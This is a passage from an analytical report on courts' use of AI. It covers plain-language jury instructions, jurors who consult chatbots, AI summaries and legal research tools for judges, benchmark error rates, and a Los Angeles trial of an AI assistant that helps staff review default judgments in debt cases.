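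Only the non-native speakers' gains on the prediction and limits questions were statistically significant. Of the three question types, prediction is the closest to a juror's work because it means applying a rule to new facts. Native speakers did slightly worse on the prediction questions with the story, though that difference could easily be chance. Among the 71% who took a second test three days later, non-native speakers who had read the stories had kept more of their correct answers on the description questions.

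Even the significant gains are a little uncertain. People in the story group read roughly three times as much about each doctrine, so the extra reading may have helped them as much as the story form did. GPT-4 also wrote the questions from the definition and the story together, which could favour those who had read both, although two legal experts tested whether the definition alone was enough to answer them. Finally, the significance tests treated each person's five answers to each type of question as if they came from five different people. This makes chance differences look more convincing than they are, and the result for prediction (p = 0.038) was already close to the usual cut-off of 0.05.

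The time savings in the trial were more encouraging. The legal experts estimated that writing a story and three questions from scratch would take at least 30 minutes, whereas reviewing GPT-4's version took about six and a half minutes. Jury instructions would need more careful review, since a small error could decide a case.

In *Translating Legalese* (2024), Ash, Kesari and colleagues tested AI summaries of 15 US Supreme Court decisions. In July 2023, 120 people each read summaries of about five decisions. Each summary was either a professional one from the legal website Justia or one GPT-4 had written for seventh-graders, who are about 12 or 13. Readers of the AI version identified which way the court had ruled about 80% of the time, against roughly 70% for readers of the Justia version. Guessing would have scored 50%, since there were only two possible answers. Identifying who won is much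 easier than applying a rule to disputed evidence, as jurors must.

Ash and colleagues told GPT-4 to persuade the reader to agree with the court, because earlier drafts had introduced counterarguments and commentary. That makes some sense for summarising a decision already made, but it would be improper in a jury instruction that touched on the facts. Lawyers who see only the finished draft would not know about such a request, so a judge who uses an LLM for jury instructions should probably show them the prompt too.

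Ash and colleagues also acknowledge that simplifying loses some accuracy. A legal professional had checked every summary in the experiment and was satisfied, but their simple summary of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools, left out the evidence of psychological harm to children. GPT-4 had worked from the court's own synopsis, which didn't mention that evidence either. A reviewer who compares a draft only with what the LLM received would not notice such an omission.

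The critique by Zimina-Poirot, Gledhill and Bouyé (2025), in *Towards Clear, Simple, and Inclusive Legal Language*, is about the purpose of simplified texts. They compare two plain versions of a clause in Britain's Equality Act, which allows someone to treat people differently because of age if they can show that the treatment is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". ChatGPT's version requires a good reason and "fair and reasonable" actions. The version by Citizens Advice, a British charity, mentions a good enough reason and gives the example of a doctor's practice that offers free flu jabs only to people over 65 because they are more likely to become seriously ill.

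Zimina-Poirot and colleagues argue that ChatGPT's text merely redefines the rule, while the charity's helps readers to use it. This is a fair comparison of writing for the public, but both versions have problems for a jury. ChatGPT's "fair and reasonable" is looser than "proportionate", which also covers whether something less harsh would have worked. The charity's text is looser still, and it omits who has to prove the reason, which ChatGPT's includes. ChatGPT's text lacks an example, but this is not a fixed limit of the technology, since GPT-4 wrote hundreds of examples for Jiang and colleagues.

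Rewriting can also change how certain a statement sounds, which matters for a standard of proof. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) studies this in scientific writing. Participants saw a scientist's finding next to an LLM's rewording of it, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that made the claim more confidently. A court could use the same blind comparison to test a draft instruction. If readers consistently thought the new text demanded more or less certainty than the old one, the judge would have good reason to reject it.

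A proper trial of AI-written jury instructions would not be hard to run. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original or AI-simplified texts in six subject areas, including law, and tested their understanding with multiple-choice questions. A similar trial could compare a pattern instruction with plain-language versions written by a person and by an LLM. It would also need to have participants decide scenarios that have a correct verdict, because jurors can understand a rule and still misapply it.

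### Writing for a particular jury

An LLM can write the same explanation at several levels of difficulty, so a court could in principle tailor its instructions to the jurors who will hear them. Some evidence supports this idea. The AI stories helped mainly non-native speakers, and people without a college degree preferred the simple court summaries to the professional ones by a wider margin than graduates did.

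Reading level is a crude measure, though. Ash and colleagues used the Flesch score, which depends only on average sentence length in words and average word length in syllables. Higher scores mean easier text. The Supreme Court's own synopses scored about 40. GPT-4's first summaries were shorter but scored only 15, because they packed the same material into denser prose, and the seventh-grade versions scored 65. A text can misstate the law and still score well because its words are short, as in "A person commits theft if he takes a bicycle that belongs to someone else."

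The judge would also need to know the jury's reading level. Testing jurors would be awkward, and guessing from their jobs or accents would be worse. If each juror got a personal version, twelve people would be arguing from twelve statements of the law. And if two defendants faced the same charge before different juries, one jury might hear a longer explanation of reasonable doubt because its members had spent more years at school. It seems better to give everyone the same easy version. Jurors who read well lose nothing by it, as long as it includes every element.

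### Jurors who ask a chatbot anyway

Half of Americans reported in 2026 that they had used an AI chatbot, up from a third in 2024, according to National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026). In June 2026, during jury selection for a murder trial in Georgia, the judge learned that a prospective juror had asked ChatGPT about the case and told others in the group its answer. The judge held the person in contempt, released the rest of the group and moved the trial to November, according to Court TV's *Murder trial postponed after juror asks ChatGPT about the case* (2026).

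A juror who consults a chatbot about the case commits misconduct, because jurors must decide on the evidence they hear in court and the law as the judge explains it. Lawyers can cross-examine a witness or object to an instruction, but they can't respond to a chatbot's answer they have never seen. The answer may also be wrong or describe another state's law.

Looking up the law is misconduct even if the juror learns nothing about the defendant. Paul Richards, a juror in a murder trial in Cardiff, read a Guardian article about joint enterprise, the doctrine under which a person can be guilty of a murder that someone else physically carried out. An usher overheard him telling other jurors about it. The court discharged the jury and started again with a new one, and Richards later went to prison for four months, according to the Press Association's *Jail for Cardiff juror who did his own research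 into murder trial* (2025). A chatbot could have gone further than this general article by applying the doctrine to the facts he typed in and suggesting a verdict.

Such research is also hard to trace. In the Heathrow case, a juror reported after the verdict that another juror had looked things up online. Police examined one of that juror's phones and found seven Google searches about a man who had already pleaded guilty, all made within six minutes on the evening before the verdict. They could not get into the juror's second phone and returned a laptop and a tablet without examining them. None of the other jurors they contacted reported hearing about any research. The Court of Appeal upheld the convictions, as Solicitors Journal's *Rosa Hicks and others* reports.

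The judges in that case had a table of the websites the juror had visited and could consider what was on them. This might be impossible with a chatbot, because if the juror deletes the conversation, an investigator who types in the same question may get a different answer. The court could then know what the juror asked but not what the juror read. As of June 2026, National Law Review knew of no reported case in which a court had overturned a civil verdict because of a juror's chatbot use. This may be because few jurors use chatbots or because few are caught.

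Courts repeatedly warn jurors against outside research, but their standard warnings do not always mention AI. The Ninth Circuit's *1.15 Conduct of the Jury* tells jurors not to consult dictionaries, search the internet or use other reference materials, and names seven social media platforms on which they must not discuss the case. It does not mention chatbots, although the court revised it in March 2025. Its general wording surely covers them, but a juror who asks a chatbot what "negligence" means might not think of this as searching the internet or communicating with anyone.

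*CALCRIM No. 101. Cautionary Admonitions* (2006), from the Judicial Council of California, forbids jurors in criminal trials from doing any research, including electronic research, and lets the judge add that jurors who break the rule may face jail or a fine. National Law Review urges judges to name AI expressly. One sentence would be enough, such as "Do not ask ChatGPT or any other AI system about this case, the people in it or the law." It would help to add that jurors may send the judge a question instead, since a juror who does not understand a word still needs to learn its meaning.

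### Explaining rulings to litigants and the public

Some judges already use AI to explain the law to people who are not deciding the case. Judge Braswell uses it to prepare for hearings with litigants who have no lawyer. She has perhaps 15 minutes to explain something complicated, so she uses an LLM to turn the legal jargon into plain language, then gives the explanation herself. In every case with a litigant who has no lawyer, she also offers a plain summary of her written decisions, but she does not use AI to draft those.

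An error in such an explanation can still do damage, for instance if a litigant misunderstands a deadline. But the judge has already done the legal reasoning, the litigant can ask questions on the spot, and the formal ruling still governs if the explanation differs from it. No similar safeguard protects a jury's verdict from a mistaken explanation of the law.

Butler also mentions judges who use AI to make avatars and videos for the public. Arizona's Supreme Court did this in March 2025, when it introduced two AI-generated presenters, Daniel and Victoria, who announce its rulings in short videos. The court supplies the words, so the AI generates only the presenters' faces and voices.

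### Simulated jurors

Researchers have also used LLMs to play jurors rather than help them. Law students at the University of North Carolina held a mock robbery trial with ChatGPT, Grok and Claude as the jury, and the commentary in Above the Law concluded that chatbots can't replace human jurors, at least not one for one. In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell gave GPT-4, Claude and Gemini a series of mock trials involving redacted confessions. The models repeatedly interpreted the evidence differently from real jurors, and their errors were not random. GPT-4 is now an old model, so newer ones might do better.

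In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), simulated jurors showed some human weaknesses, such as sticking to early impressions and siding with defendants they had something in common with. But each responded alone, without the discussion in which real jurors have to reach agreement.

Simulated jurors would probably be bad at finding the confusing phrases in a draft instruction before real jurors hear it, because an LLM trained on large amounts of legal text has little trouble with a phrase like "preponderance of the evidence".

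## AI summaries, legal research and questions for hearings

A judge who tries a case without a jury has to find the evidence again after the trial, in a file that can run to thousands of pages. AI tools can turn that file into a timeline, a summary of each side's arguments, a list of relevant statutes and earlier cases, or questions for the lawyers. A judge who reads the tool's version first may never open some of the original documents.

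### From the file to the answer

In the invented supermarket case, the supermarket asks the judge to end the lawsuit without a trial, arguing that nobody can show where the water came from. The file contains both sides' briefs (their written arguments), statements from the shopper and four employees, the freezer's repair record and a few hundred emails.

A clerk uploads the documents to a secure site. Software turns scanned pages into searchable text and splits everything into short passages, each tagged with its document and page. The clerk asks, "What is the evidence that the freezer was leaking?" In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search finds the passages closest to the question in wording or meaning, and the LLM uses them to write an answer with links to their pages. The LLM doesn't receive passages that the search misses.

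To build a timeline, the system looks for dated events and sorts them. It can go wrong if an email gives the date only as "last Tuesday". To summarize the arguments, the LLM needs both briefs, preferably in full. Listing authorities also requires searching a legal database, because the file contains only the cases the lawyers chose to cite. Questions for the hearing usually come last, when the LLM can compare the briefs with the evidence and look for points that one side raised and the other never answered.

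### A voting-law trial in Texas

Judge Xavier Rodriguez tested these tools on a real case, a challenge to two dozen provisions of a 2021 Texas election law. *Judging AI* (Rodriguez, 2025) reports that the trial had about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. Finding material was hard because the federal courts' filing system relies on keyword searches, which return too many results and still miss relevant documents, and many of its scanned documents have no searchable text.

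Rodriguez's chambers uploaded about a thousand documents to Merlin, a commercial tool for searching evidence, after the court's IT department had checked the company's security. The documents included the testimony, the exhibits, the briefs and his earlier orders. He reports that his staff could then find key documents and testimony quickly, without complicated searches. He doesn't say how many relevant documents the searches missed, and counting them would have meant reading the whole record.

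An experienced lawyer or paralegal reportedly needs an hour to summarise about 25 pages of testimony. At that rate, the transcript would take 200 hours, and Rodriguez's clerks and interns were slower. Merlin took seconds to summarise the evidence on curbside voting, in which an election worker brings the ballot to a voter's car. Rodriguez published its summary next to an intern's, which was based on one day of one witness's testimony. He found the intern's summary more focused and more useful for copying into an opinion. Merlin's was more general, but it drew on several witnesses, and he used its links to start looking for the evidence.

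Rodriguez does not discuss another difference between the two summaries. The intern's says that voters often wait for a worker to come out, that the process can take more than 45 minutes, and that the disputed law requires a private helper to sign an oath. Merlin's omits all of this, but mentions that election workers in Harris County are trained and that curbside voting is considered as secure as voting indoors. None of Merlin's citations leads to the transcript pages that the intern used.

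The comparison was not fair, because the intern knew which testimony to read, but it shows that links do little to reveal omissions. Even if every link in Merlin's summary is correct, a judge who clicks on all of them will not learn about the 45 minutes.

Merlin was then running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Newer models would probably write a better summary of the same passages, but they would still depend on the search. In a later test of drafting, Merlin's model wrote from 1,685 summaries it had made of the uploaded documents, so it couldn't use any fact the summaries had left out.

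Rodriguez also tried Clearbrief, which works inside Microsoft Word. It makes timelines and summaries of depositions (testimony taken before trial), and it scores how well a cited source supports a sentence. His chambers use it to prepare for hearings and to check lawyers' briefs and their own drafts. Using AI to check text is safer than using it to summarise, because a person has already written the text, and if the tool misses an error, the judge is no worse off than without it, as long as people still check just as carefully themselves.

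### New Jersey's internal tool

Unlike Rodriguez, who had to rely on outside companies, New Jersey's courts built their own tool, which Law360's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption* describes. The tool uses a publicly available LLM but runs inside the court system's protected infrastructure. Only court users can log in, and they can upload internal documents and ask questions about them. A pilot began with 11 people in early 2025, and the tool now has more than 2,000 users. The courts invite every user to online training, and administrators travel around the state to teach in person.

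This arrangement protects confidential documents, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate. New Jersey's officials gave Law360 no figures for errors or time saved, so the growth in users is evidence only that court staff want such a tool.

Judge Nichole Patton told Law360 that judges in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, had not been cleared to use AI, and that colleagues without law clerks were receiving papers, apparently written with AI, that contained facts that "really don't exist".

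### Five kinds of failure

| Failure | What it might look like in the supermarket case | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented authority | An appeal decision about leaking freezers that no court ever gave | Look up every case in a legal database |
| Real case misdescribed | A real decision, cited as making shops liable for every leak, that covered only leaks the shop knew about | Read the cited passage and check whether a later case overruled it |
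| Omitted fact | A timeline without the email, sent two days before the fall, that reports water by the freezer | Read the key documents in full and ask both sides what is missing |
| Slanted framing | "The freezer had been repaired, but the plaintiff claims it leaked" | Compare the summary with the opening pages of each brief |
| Question that argues one side | "Since nobody saw a leak, how can you win?" | Write the matching question for the other side |

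An invented case is the easiest of these errors to catch. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) calls it the simplest failure and argues that even a real authority must support the claim in that jurisdiction, on that date and at that stage of the case. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* repeats an example from an older version of the research tool Lexis+ AI, which described a rule as good law and cited the case that had overruled it, so checking that the case existed would not have caught the error. In *AI and the Courts: New Frontiers in Legal Writing and Research* (2026), Judge Gerald Lebovits warns New York judges about answers that present a federal rule or another state's rule as New York law.

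AI can do some of the citation checking. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested fourteen configurations of leading models on citations with planted errors. The models caught 93% to 100% of the easiest errors. When the case was right and only the page number was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. A judge could reasonably use such a checker to find bad citations, but not to confirm that the remaining citations are correct.

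Omissions are harder to notice than invented cases because they leave nothing to look up. If a research memo cites twenty cases, a judge can find every invented one with twenty searches. The missing email about the freezer has no entry in the timeline, so finding it means reading a few hundred emails, which is the work the timeline was supposed to save. Correct entries make the omission even harder to notice, because a judge who has clicked on ten good links has reason to trust the timeline.

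*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats errors as inevitable and focuses on showing reviewers what a summary omits and which of its claims lack support. That should help, but a program can flag a missing fact only if it has identified the fact as important. The lawyers are probably a better safeguard. If the judge sent both sides the timeline before the hearing, the shopper's lawyer would point out the missing email. This works less well when one side has no lawyer, and judges may be reluctant to share working notes.

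An AI tool's bias toward one side can go unnoticed even when its answer is right. In the drafting test, the two sides disagreed about which legal standard applied, and Merlin used the plaintiffs' standard. Rodriguez suspects it did so simply because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs. He had applied the same standard himself, so he had no reason to object to the result. A judge could test for this bias by giving the tool one brief from each side, then repeating the request with the briefs in the opposite order. If the second summary favors a different side, neither version is safe to rely on.

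The judge's own wording can introduce slant too. Suppose the judge copies a question from the shopper's brief: "Which cases hold that a shop must inspect its freezers every day?" If there is no such duty, the AI should say so. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, found high error rates when questions contained a false assumption. A safer question would be, "How often must a shop inspect its freezers, if at all?"

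Questions for a hearing are less risky than summaries in one respect, because the judge asks them aloud. If the judge says, "Since nobody saw a leak, how can you win?", the shopper's lawyer can answer that a repair record and an email are evidence too. A fairer list would also include a question for the supermarket's lawyer about what evidence there is that the shopper dropped a bottle. But the lawyers can't respond to a question that the tool didn't suggest and the judge didn't think of. No published experiment appears to have measured whether AI-written questions favour one side.

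### How often research tools are wrong

The best-known error rates for AI legal research tools are out of date. In 2024, Stanford researchers tested tools from the two largest legal publishers. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reported that the tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 did without a legal database. Both publishers have since released new products, LexisNexis's Protégé in January 2025 and Westlaw's CoCounsel in August 2025.

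No public test seems to have measured the error rate of those newer products. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, but one brief doesn't show how common such errors are.

*VLAIR*, a study by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, tested three smaller legal products and ChatGPT in July 2025 on 200 questions about US law. When the products gave an answer, it was accurate 78% to 81% of the time, and ChatGPT did as well as the specialist tools. Lawyers who answered the same questions without AI scored 69% overall, against 74% to 78% for the products. The lawyers wrote shorter answers, which may have lowered their marks for completeness. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the study included none of the market leaders.

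A harder test followed in 2026. For Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Research Bench*, practising lawyers wrote 413 research questions, each with a checklist of what a correct answer must contain, nine items on average. An answer counted as fully correct only if it met every item and its sources were genuine. The models could search the web and a database of court decisions, and most runs took less than an hour. These were the three best of thirteen models, all released between February and June 2026:

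| Model | Fully correct, with search | Fully correct, from memory | Average partial credit, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 8.7% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 6.8% | 83.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 7.3% | 85.6% |

By 17 August 2026, a newer model, Claude Opus 5, had reached 55.3% fully correct and 90.6% with partial credit, according to the test's online leaderboard, Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026).

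The two scores are far apart partly because errors on individual items add up. A model with a 94% chance of getting each of nine items right, independently of the others, would get all nine right only 57% of the time. But many of the failures were serious. Across the thirteen models, 29.5% of answers missed a central element, such as the main legal conclusion, while only 4.3% got all the content right and failed because of a bad source. A judge who checked only whether the citations were real would therefore catch few of the wrong answers.

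Every model did worse when it had to reconcile conflicting authorities, and such conflicts are often why a question reaches a judge. Family law was the hardest area, and even Claude Opus 5 got only 40.9% of those questions fully right. An LLM graded the answers, though its marks agreed with the majority of a panel of lawyers about 87% of the time. Drozdov and colleagues did not give the same questions to lawyers working under time pressure, so the results don't show whether a law clerk would score above 55%.

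The newest figures come from *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), which tested 33 models on questions drawn from Thai court decisions, with results up to 13 November 2026. Answering from memory, Claude Fable 5.2 cited 4,940 sections of Thai statutes, only one of which did not exist. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157, all of which existed. At the other extreme, 53% of the sections cited by Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a small open model, did not exist. A court that runs a small model on its own computers to protect confidential files may therefore lose accuracy.

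Even the best models often failed to find the right law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how well its citations matched the court's, with penalties for missing and irrelevant sections. With a search tool, commercial models averaged between 0.46 and 0.66. They reached 0.86 to 0.92 when the researchers gave them the right sections, so finding the law was evidently harder for them than citing it.

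A search can also find the right section of a law but return the wrong version. In one study, about half of 156,650 Thai decisions cited law that has since changed. A judge deciding a dispute about events in 2019 usually needs the law as it stood in 2019, but a link to the current text would look correct.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without search and found that only about half of the legal rules the models cited were correct. Both this result and the Thai one are compatible with AI that rarely makes up law but often cites the wrong law. The Colombian study counted a real rule that did not fit the question as an error, whereas the Thai count of inventions covers only sections that do not exist. The two studies also tested different models.

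Das and colleagues tested eight RAG systems on European data protection law and a national civil code, using models that are now old. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim. On data protection law, GPT-5 made such a claim in 20% of answers with a keyword search and in 36% with a search by meaning. Because the search method makes such a difference, a court buying a research tool can't judge it by which LLM it uses.

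The briefs that judges receive may also contain AI hallucinations. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving such hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. If a lawyer's brief cites an invented case, an AI summary of the brief may repeat the case as real. Judges should look up the authorities cited in a brief before relying on any summary of it.

### Highlighting the text instead of replacing it

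Published tests of summaries and timelines are scarcer and older than those of legal research. Vals AI tested commercial tools on summaries and timelines in February 2025, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025), but the models behind such tools have changed since. The tests also graded only the output, not whether it helped the person reading it, and even an accurate summary may not help.

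Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, tested AI summaries and highlighting with 206 law students. Each student read three complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, and answered questions about them with the text still on screen. The researchers randomly assigned the students to see a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting in the text, both or neither. Darker highlighting marked words that had more influence on the summary.

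Highlighting cut the time students needed by about 30%, with no measured loss of quality. The summary alone made no difference to speed or quality. Students who had both were faster than those with no help, but they saved less time than students who had only highlighting.

The summaries were probably too short to help. One summary was that the defendant had used false and misleading information to collect a debt, but students had to answer questions about details such as the state where the debt collector had an address for service. They had to go back to the complaint for these, so the summary only added to their reading. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a page-long summary with links, like Merlin's.

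In a parallel study with the same participants, students divided their time between the sections of a document in the same proportions with or without highlighting, which suggests that it didn't draw them away from the unshaded text. The researchers used only the 58 complaints, from an initial 100, for which two lawyers had rated the AI's summary as ready to publish, so the results don't show what happens when the shading falls on the wrong passages. Thomson Reuters, which owns the tool, supplied two of the four researchers and gave the team access to it, under a contract that guaranteed their academic freedom.

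The main advantage of highlighting for a judge is that it removes nothing from the file. If the software fails to shade the email about the freezer, the judge may still come across it while reading. Highlights can also be combined with specific questions about a document. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that does this for checking debt cases in Los Angeles.

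## Checking a case file against a list of legal requirements

Each year, staff at the Los Angeles Superior Court check as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt-collection cases. They have about four minutes per case to go through more than a dozen legal requirements. Defendants rarely help with this, because only 6% of them respond. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* describes the Default Assistant, a tool that Stanford researchers designed with the court's judges and research attorneys. It also reports a test of how well people check cases with the tool.

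### What the court had missed

Debt buyers are companies that buy unpaid debts from banks and other lenders and then sue to collect them. A debt can be sold several times, so the company that sues may have only incomplete records of the original account. California therefore requires debt buyers to support their main claims with business records and a sworn declaration. If a debt buyer has not complied, the court "shall not enter a default judgment", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

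The researchers audited 188 cases from 2023 and 2024 in which the court had granted a debt buyer's request. Law students checked each case against guidelines that the team had written with the court, taking about 14 minutes per case. The majority view of three students counted as the correct answer.

| What the court should have done | Share of the 188 cases | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Refused judgment | 4% | The debt buyer sued too late |
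| Reduced the amount | 10% | The request asked for more than the original complaint |
| Required an amendment first | 32% | Nothing in the evidence supported the debtor's address |

The researchers estimate that the court may enter over a thousand erroneous default judgments a year. This figure is rough, because the 4% rate is based on only seven or eight of 188 cases and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%. Also, not all of the 30,000 requests come from debt buyers.

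Other courts may well do worse than Los Angeles. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) cites research from California, Connecticut and Minnesota suggesting that courts often don't check debt buyers' documents thoroughly, although the law requires it. Stanford's Rhode Center, which helped to build the tool, considers Los Angeles a national leader simply for assigning staff to check these documents.

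The law students did not always agree, even at 14 minutes a case. On whether the evidence supported the balance of the debt, they gave the same answer 92% of the time, but most cases pass this check, so they would often have agreed by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement. A majority of three students is more reliable than one, but some of the answers treated as correct are probably wrong.

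### From scanned pages to a recommendation

A case file has about 55 pages on average, some of them scanned images. The Default Assistant handles each legal question in the same way:

1. Software converts the pages to text and keeps the layout of tables.
2. A search picks out the four or ten pages closest in meaning to the question.
3. An LLM (GPT-4.1, now an old model) copies out the quotes and tables it needs from those pages.
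4. Ordinary text-matching software looks for each quote in the file. It replaces the LLM's copy with the file's exact words and discards any quote it can't find.
5. The LLM receives only the surviving quotes and tables. From these it writes a recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", and a short explanation with citations.
6. A person reads the recommendation, opens the original page if necessary and records a decision.

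This method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) with an extra check in step 4. In many RAG systems, the LLM writes its answer and citations together, so it can cite a real page for a claim that the page doesn't support. Here the LLM has to find its evidence before it writes, and a program that cannot make up evidence confirms that the evidence exists.

The check makes a fictitious quote very unlikely, but a genuine quote can still mislead. The LLM may misinterpret it, or the search may have missed another page that contradicts it. A misread digit in a scanned date might also go unnoticed if the software compares the quote with the converted text. The reviewer could catch that error on the original page, where the tool highlights the passage.

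### The last payment date

One requirement is that the debt buyer sued in time. California's *Code of Civil Procedure section 337* (Public.Law) allows four years to sue over a written contract or an account and bars suits to collect the debt after that. The tool splits this requirement into three questions: whether the complaint gives the date of the last payment, whether records in a sworn declaration support that date, and whether the debt buyer filed the complaint within four years of it. If any answer is no, the case fails the requirement.

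In an example from the study, the LLM answered the first question with a sentence from page 2 of the complaint: "The date of last payment on the credit account was on December 4, 2022." The tool recommended "Satisfied" and showed the quote underneath, with a link to the page. The reviewer then had to choose "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied".

Suppose the debt buyer filed this complaint in March 2024, and the bank's account history, attached to the declaration, shows a last payment in January 2019. Going by the complaint alone, the debt buyer sued more than two years before the deadline, but the account history contradicts the complaint and makes the claim more than a year late. If the tool finds the account history, the reviewer can compare two dates without searching 55 pages.

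If the search finds no records that support the date, the tool flags the requirement for a person to check. This is safer than the missing email in the supermarket timeline, because the lack of evidence triggers a warning. The dangerous error is finding a document that supports the date but missing another that contradicts it.

The list of questions can also be wrong. According to FindLaw, the statute lets a debt buyer give "the date of default or the date of the last payment", but the study describes a requirement to give the date of last payment. A complaint that gives only the date of default would comply with the statute's wording but might fail the check.

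The limit is also not always four years. California appeal judges have applied Delaware's three-year limit to a credit card debt because the card agreement chose Delaware law. If a debt buyer sued on such a card three and a half years after the last payment, the case would pass the four-year check even though the claim was too late. To notice this, someone would have to read the card agreement and decide which state's law applied.

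### The trial

The researchers recruited 66 law students and gave them 80 minutes of training designed with a research attorney from the court. They randomly assigned the students to work with or without the tool, in separate rooms. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Both groups saw the same checklist and files, but only the group with the tool saw the AI's recommendations and citations.

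The analysis compares 204 pairs of reviews, one with the tool and one without it in each pair. (Twelve cases for each of 66 students would make 792 reviews, but the comparison includes only 408, and the paper does not explain the difference.) Average accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher with the tool, rising from about 88% to about 94%. Students with the tool were also 25.9% faster, taking about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49, but were hardly more confident in their answers.

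| Requirement | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool | Tool alone | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 88% | 87% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% | 30% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 31% |
| Every later owner of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% | 18% |
| Copy of the contract or a statement | 95% | 98% | 96% | 7% |
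| Valid sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | 30% |
| Request no higher than the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 24% |

The accuracy gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, and so are all the time savings except those for later owners and the contract. Students saved the most time where they would otherwise have searched many pages for one fact. They saved less on tracing the owners of the debt, which takes more reasoning, and on finding the contract, which is usually in an obvious place.

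Each group made 1,428 decisions, seven for each of 204 reviews. The published rates imply that students without the tool made about 167 errors, missing 22 defects and wrongly objecting about 145 times to a requirement that the debt buyer had met. Students with the tool made about 91 errors, missing 14 defects and wrongly objecting 77 times. About nine-tenths of the improvement came from fewer wrong objections.

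That is useful because a false alarm can delay a valid claim, but it mostly benefits debt buyers. The court, by contrast, objected too rarely. In a random sample of 92 requests, it had rejected none over these requirements, although the audit found six that it should have refused. The students objected much more readily, perhaps because they had an explicit checklist and more time. The researchers suggest that the tool might catch more defects for hurried staff than it did for the students, which is plausible but untested.

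### How few defects there were

| Requirement | Defects in the 204 reviews | Found without the tool | Found with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 32 | 29 | 31 |
| Debtor's last known address | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| Request no higher than the complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Every later owner of the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 |
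| Copy of the contract or a statement | 0 | – | – |
| Valid sworn declaration | 0 | – | – |

The detection rate for defective addresses fell from 0.68 to 0.63, a difference of one defect. The rate for excessive requests rose from 0.61 to 0.94, a difference of six. The paper attributes both changes to "only one or two cases", which is true only of the addresses. Six is still a small number, and some reviews covered the same case, so fewer than 18 files may have contained excessive requests.

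The tool led students to find six more excessive requests but also to object to about five more valid ones, so accuracy on that requirement rose by less than one percentage point.

Only 11 of the defects in the reviews were serious enough for the court to refuse judgment. Students found eight of them without the tool and nine with it. No case lacked a valid declaration, so the 99% score for that requirement shows that students with the tool rarely raised a false alarm, but not whether they would notice a missing declaration.

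Such small numbers change easily. An earlier version of the study, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), used 217 pairs of reviews. In it, students with the tool found 13 of 17 incorrect balances, and those without it found 14. In the later version, which excludes some of the cases, students with the tool found slightly more than those without it.

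Pew Charitable Trusts and others now say that AI-supported review can reduce errors by 53%, a figure that comes from the earlier version. Worledge and colleagues reported that reduction only for the balance of the debt, one of the seven requirements. The later version implies that the tool cut errors by about 45% across all seven, which is still impressive, but most of those errors were false alarms.

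### When the tool is wrong

Over-reliance means following a wrong AI recommendation in a case one would have decided correctly alone. The researchers measured it by counting how often a student with the tool accepted a wrong recommendation on a requirement that a student without the tool had reviewed correctly. This happened in only a few cases per requirement, but across the requirements. Students caught most of the tool's mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its errors.

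The students, however, added little to the tool's accuracy. The tool alone was more accurate than unaided students on every requirement. Students using the tool were one to three percentage points more accurate than the tool alone on six of the seven requirements, but less accurate on excessive requests. Their average advantage was about one point, which the researchers did not find statistically significant. So accuracy on these seven checks can't be the main reason to keep a person in charge. A person can notice problems that are not on the list, such as the Delaware clause, and has the authority to decide, though accuracy scores don't measure how much the tool influences that decision.

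The trial cannot show how much the citations helped, because no group saw recommendations without them. Two studies in other settings suggest that citations can help. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while citations were associated with less over-reliance. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people appeared to rate a chatbot's incorrect claims about data as less accurate when the claims came with citations than when they came with no explanation.

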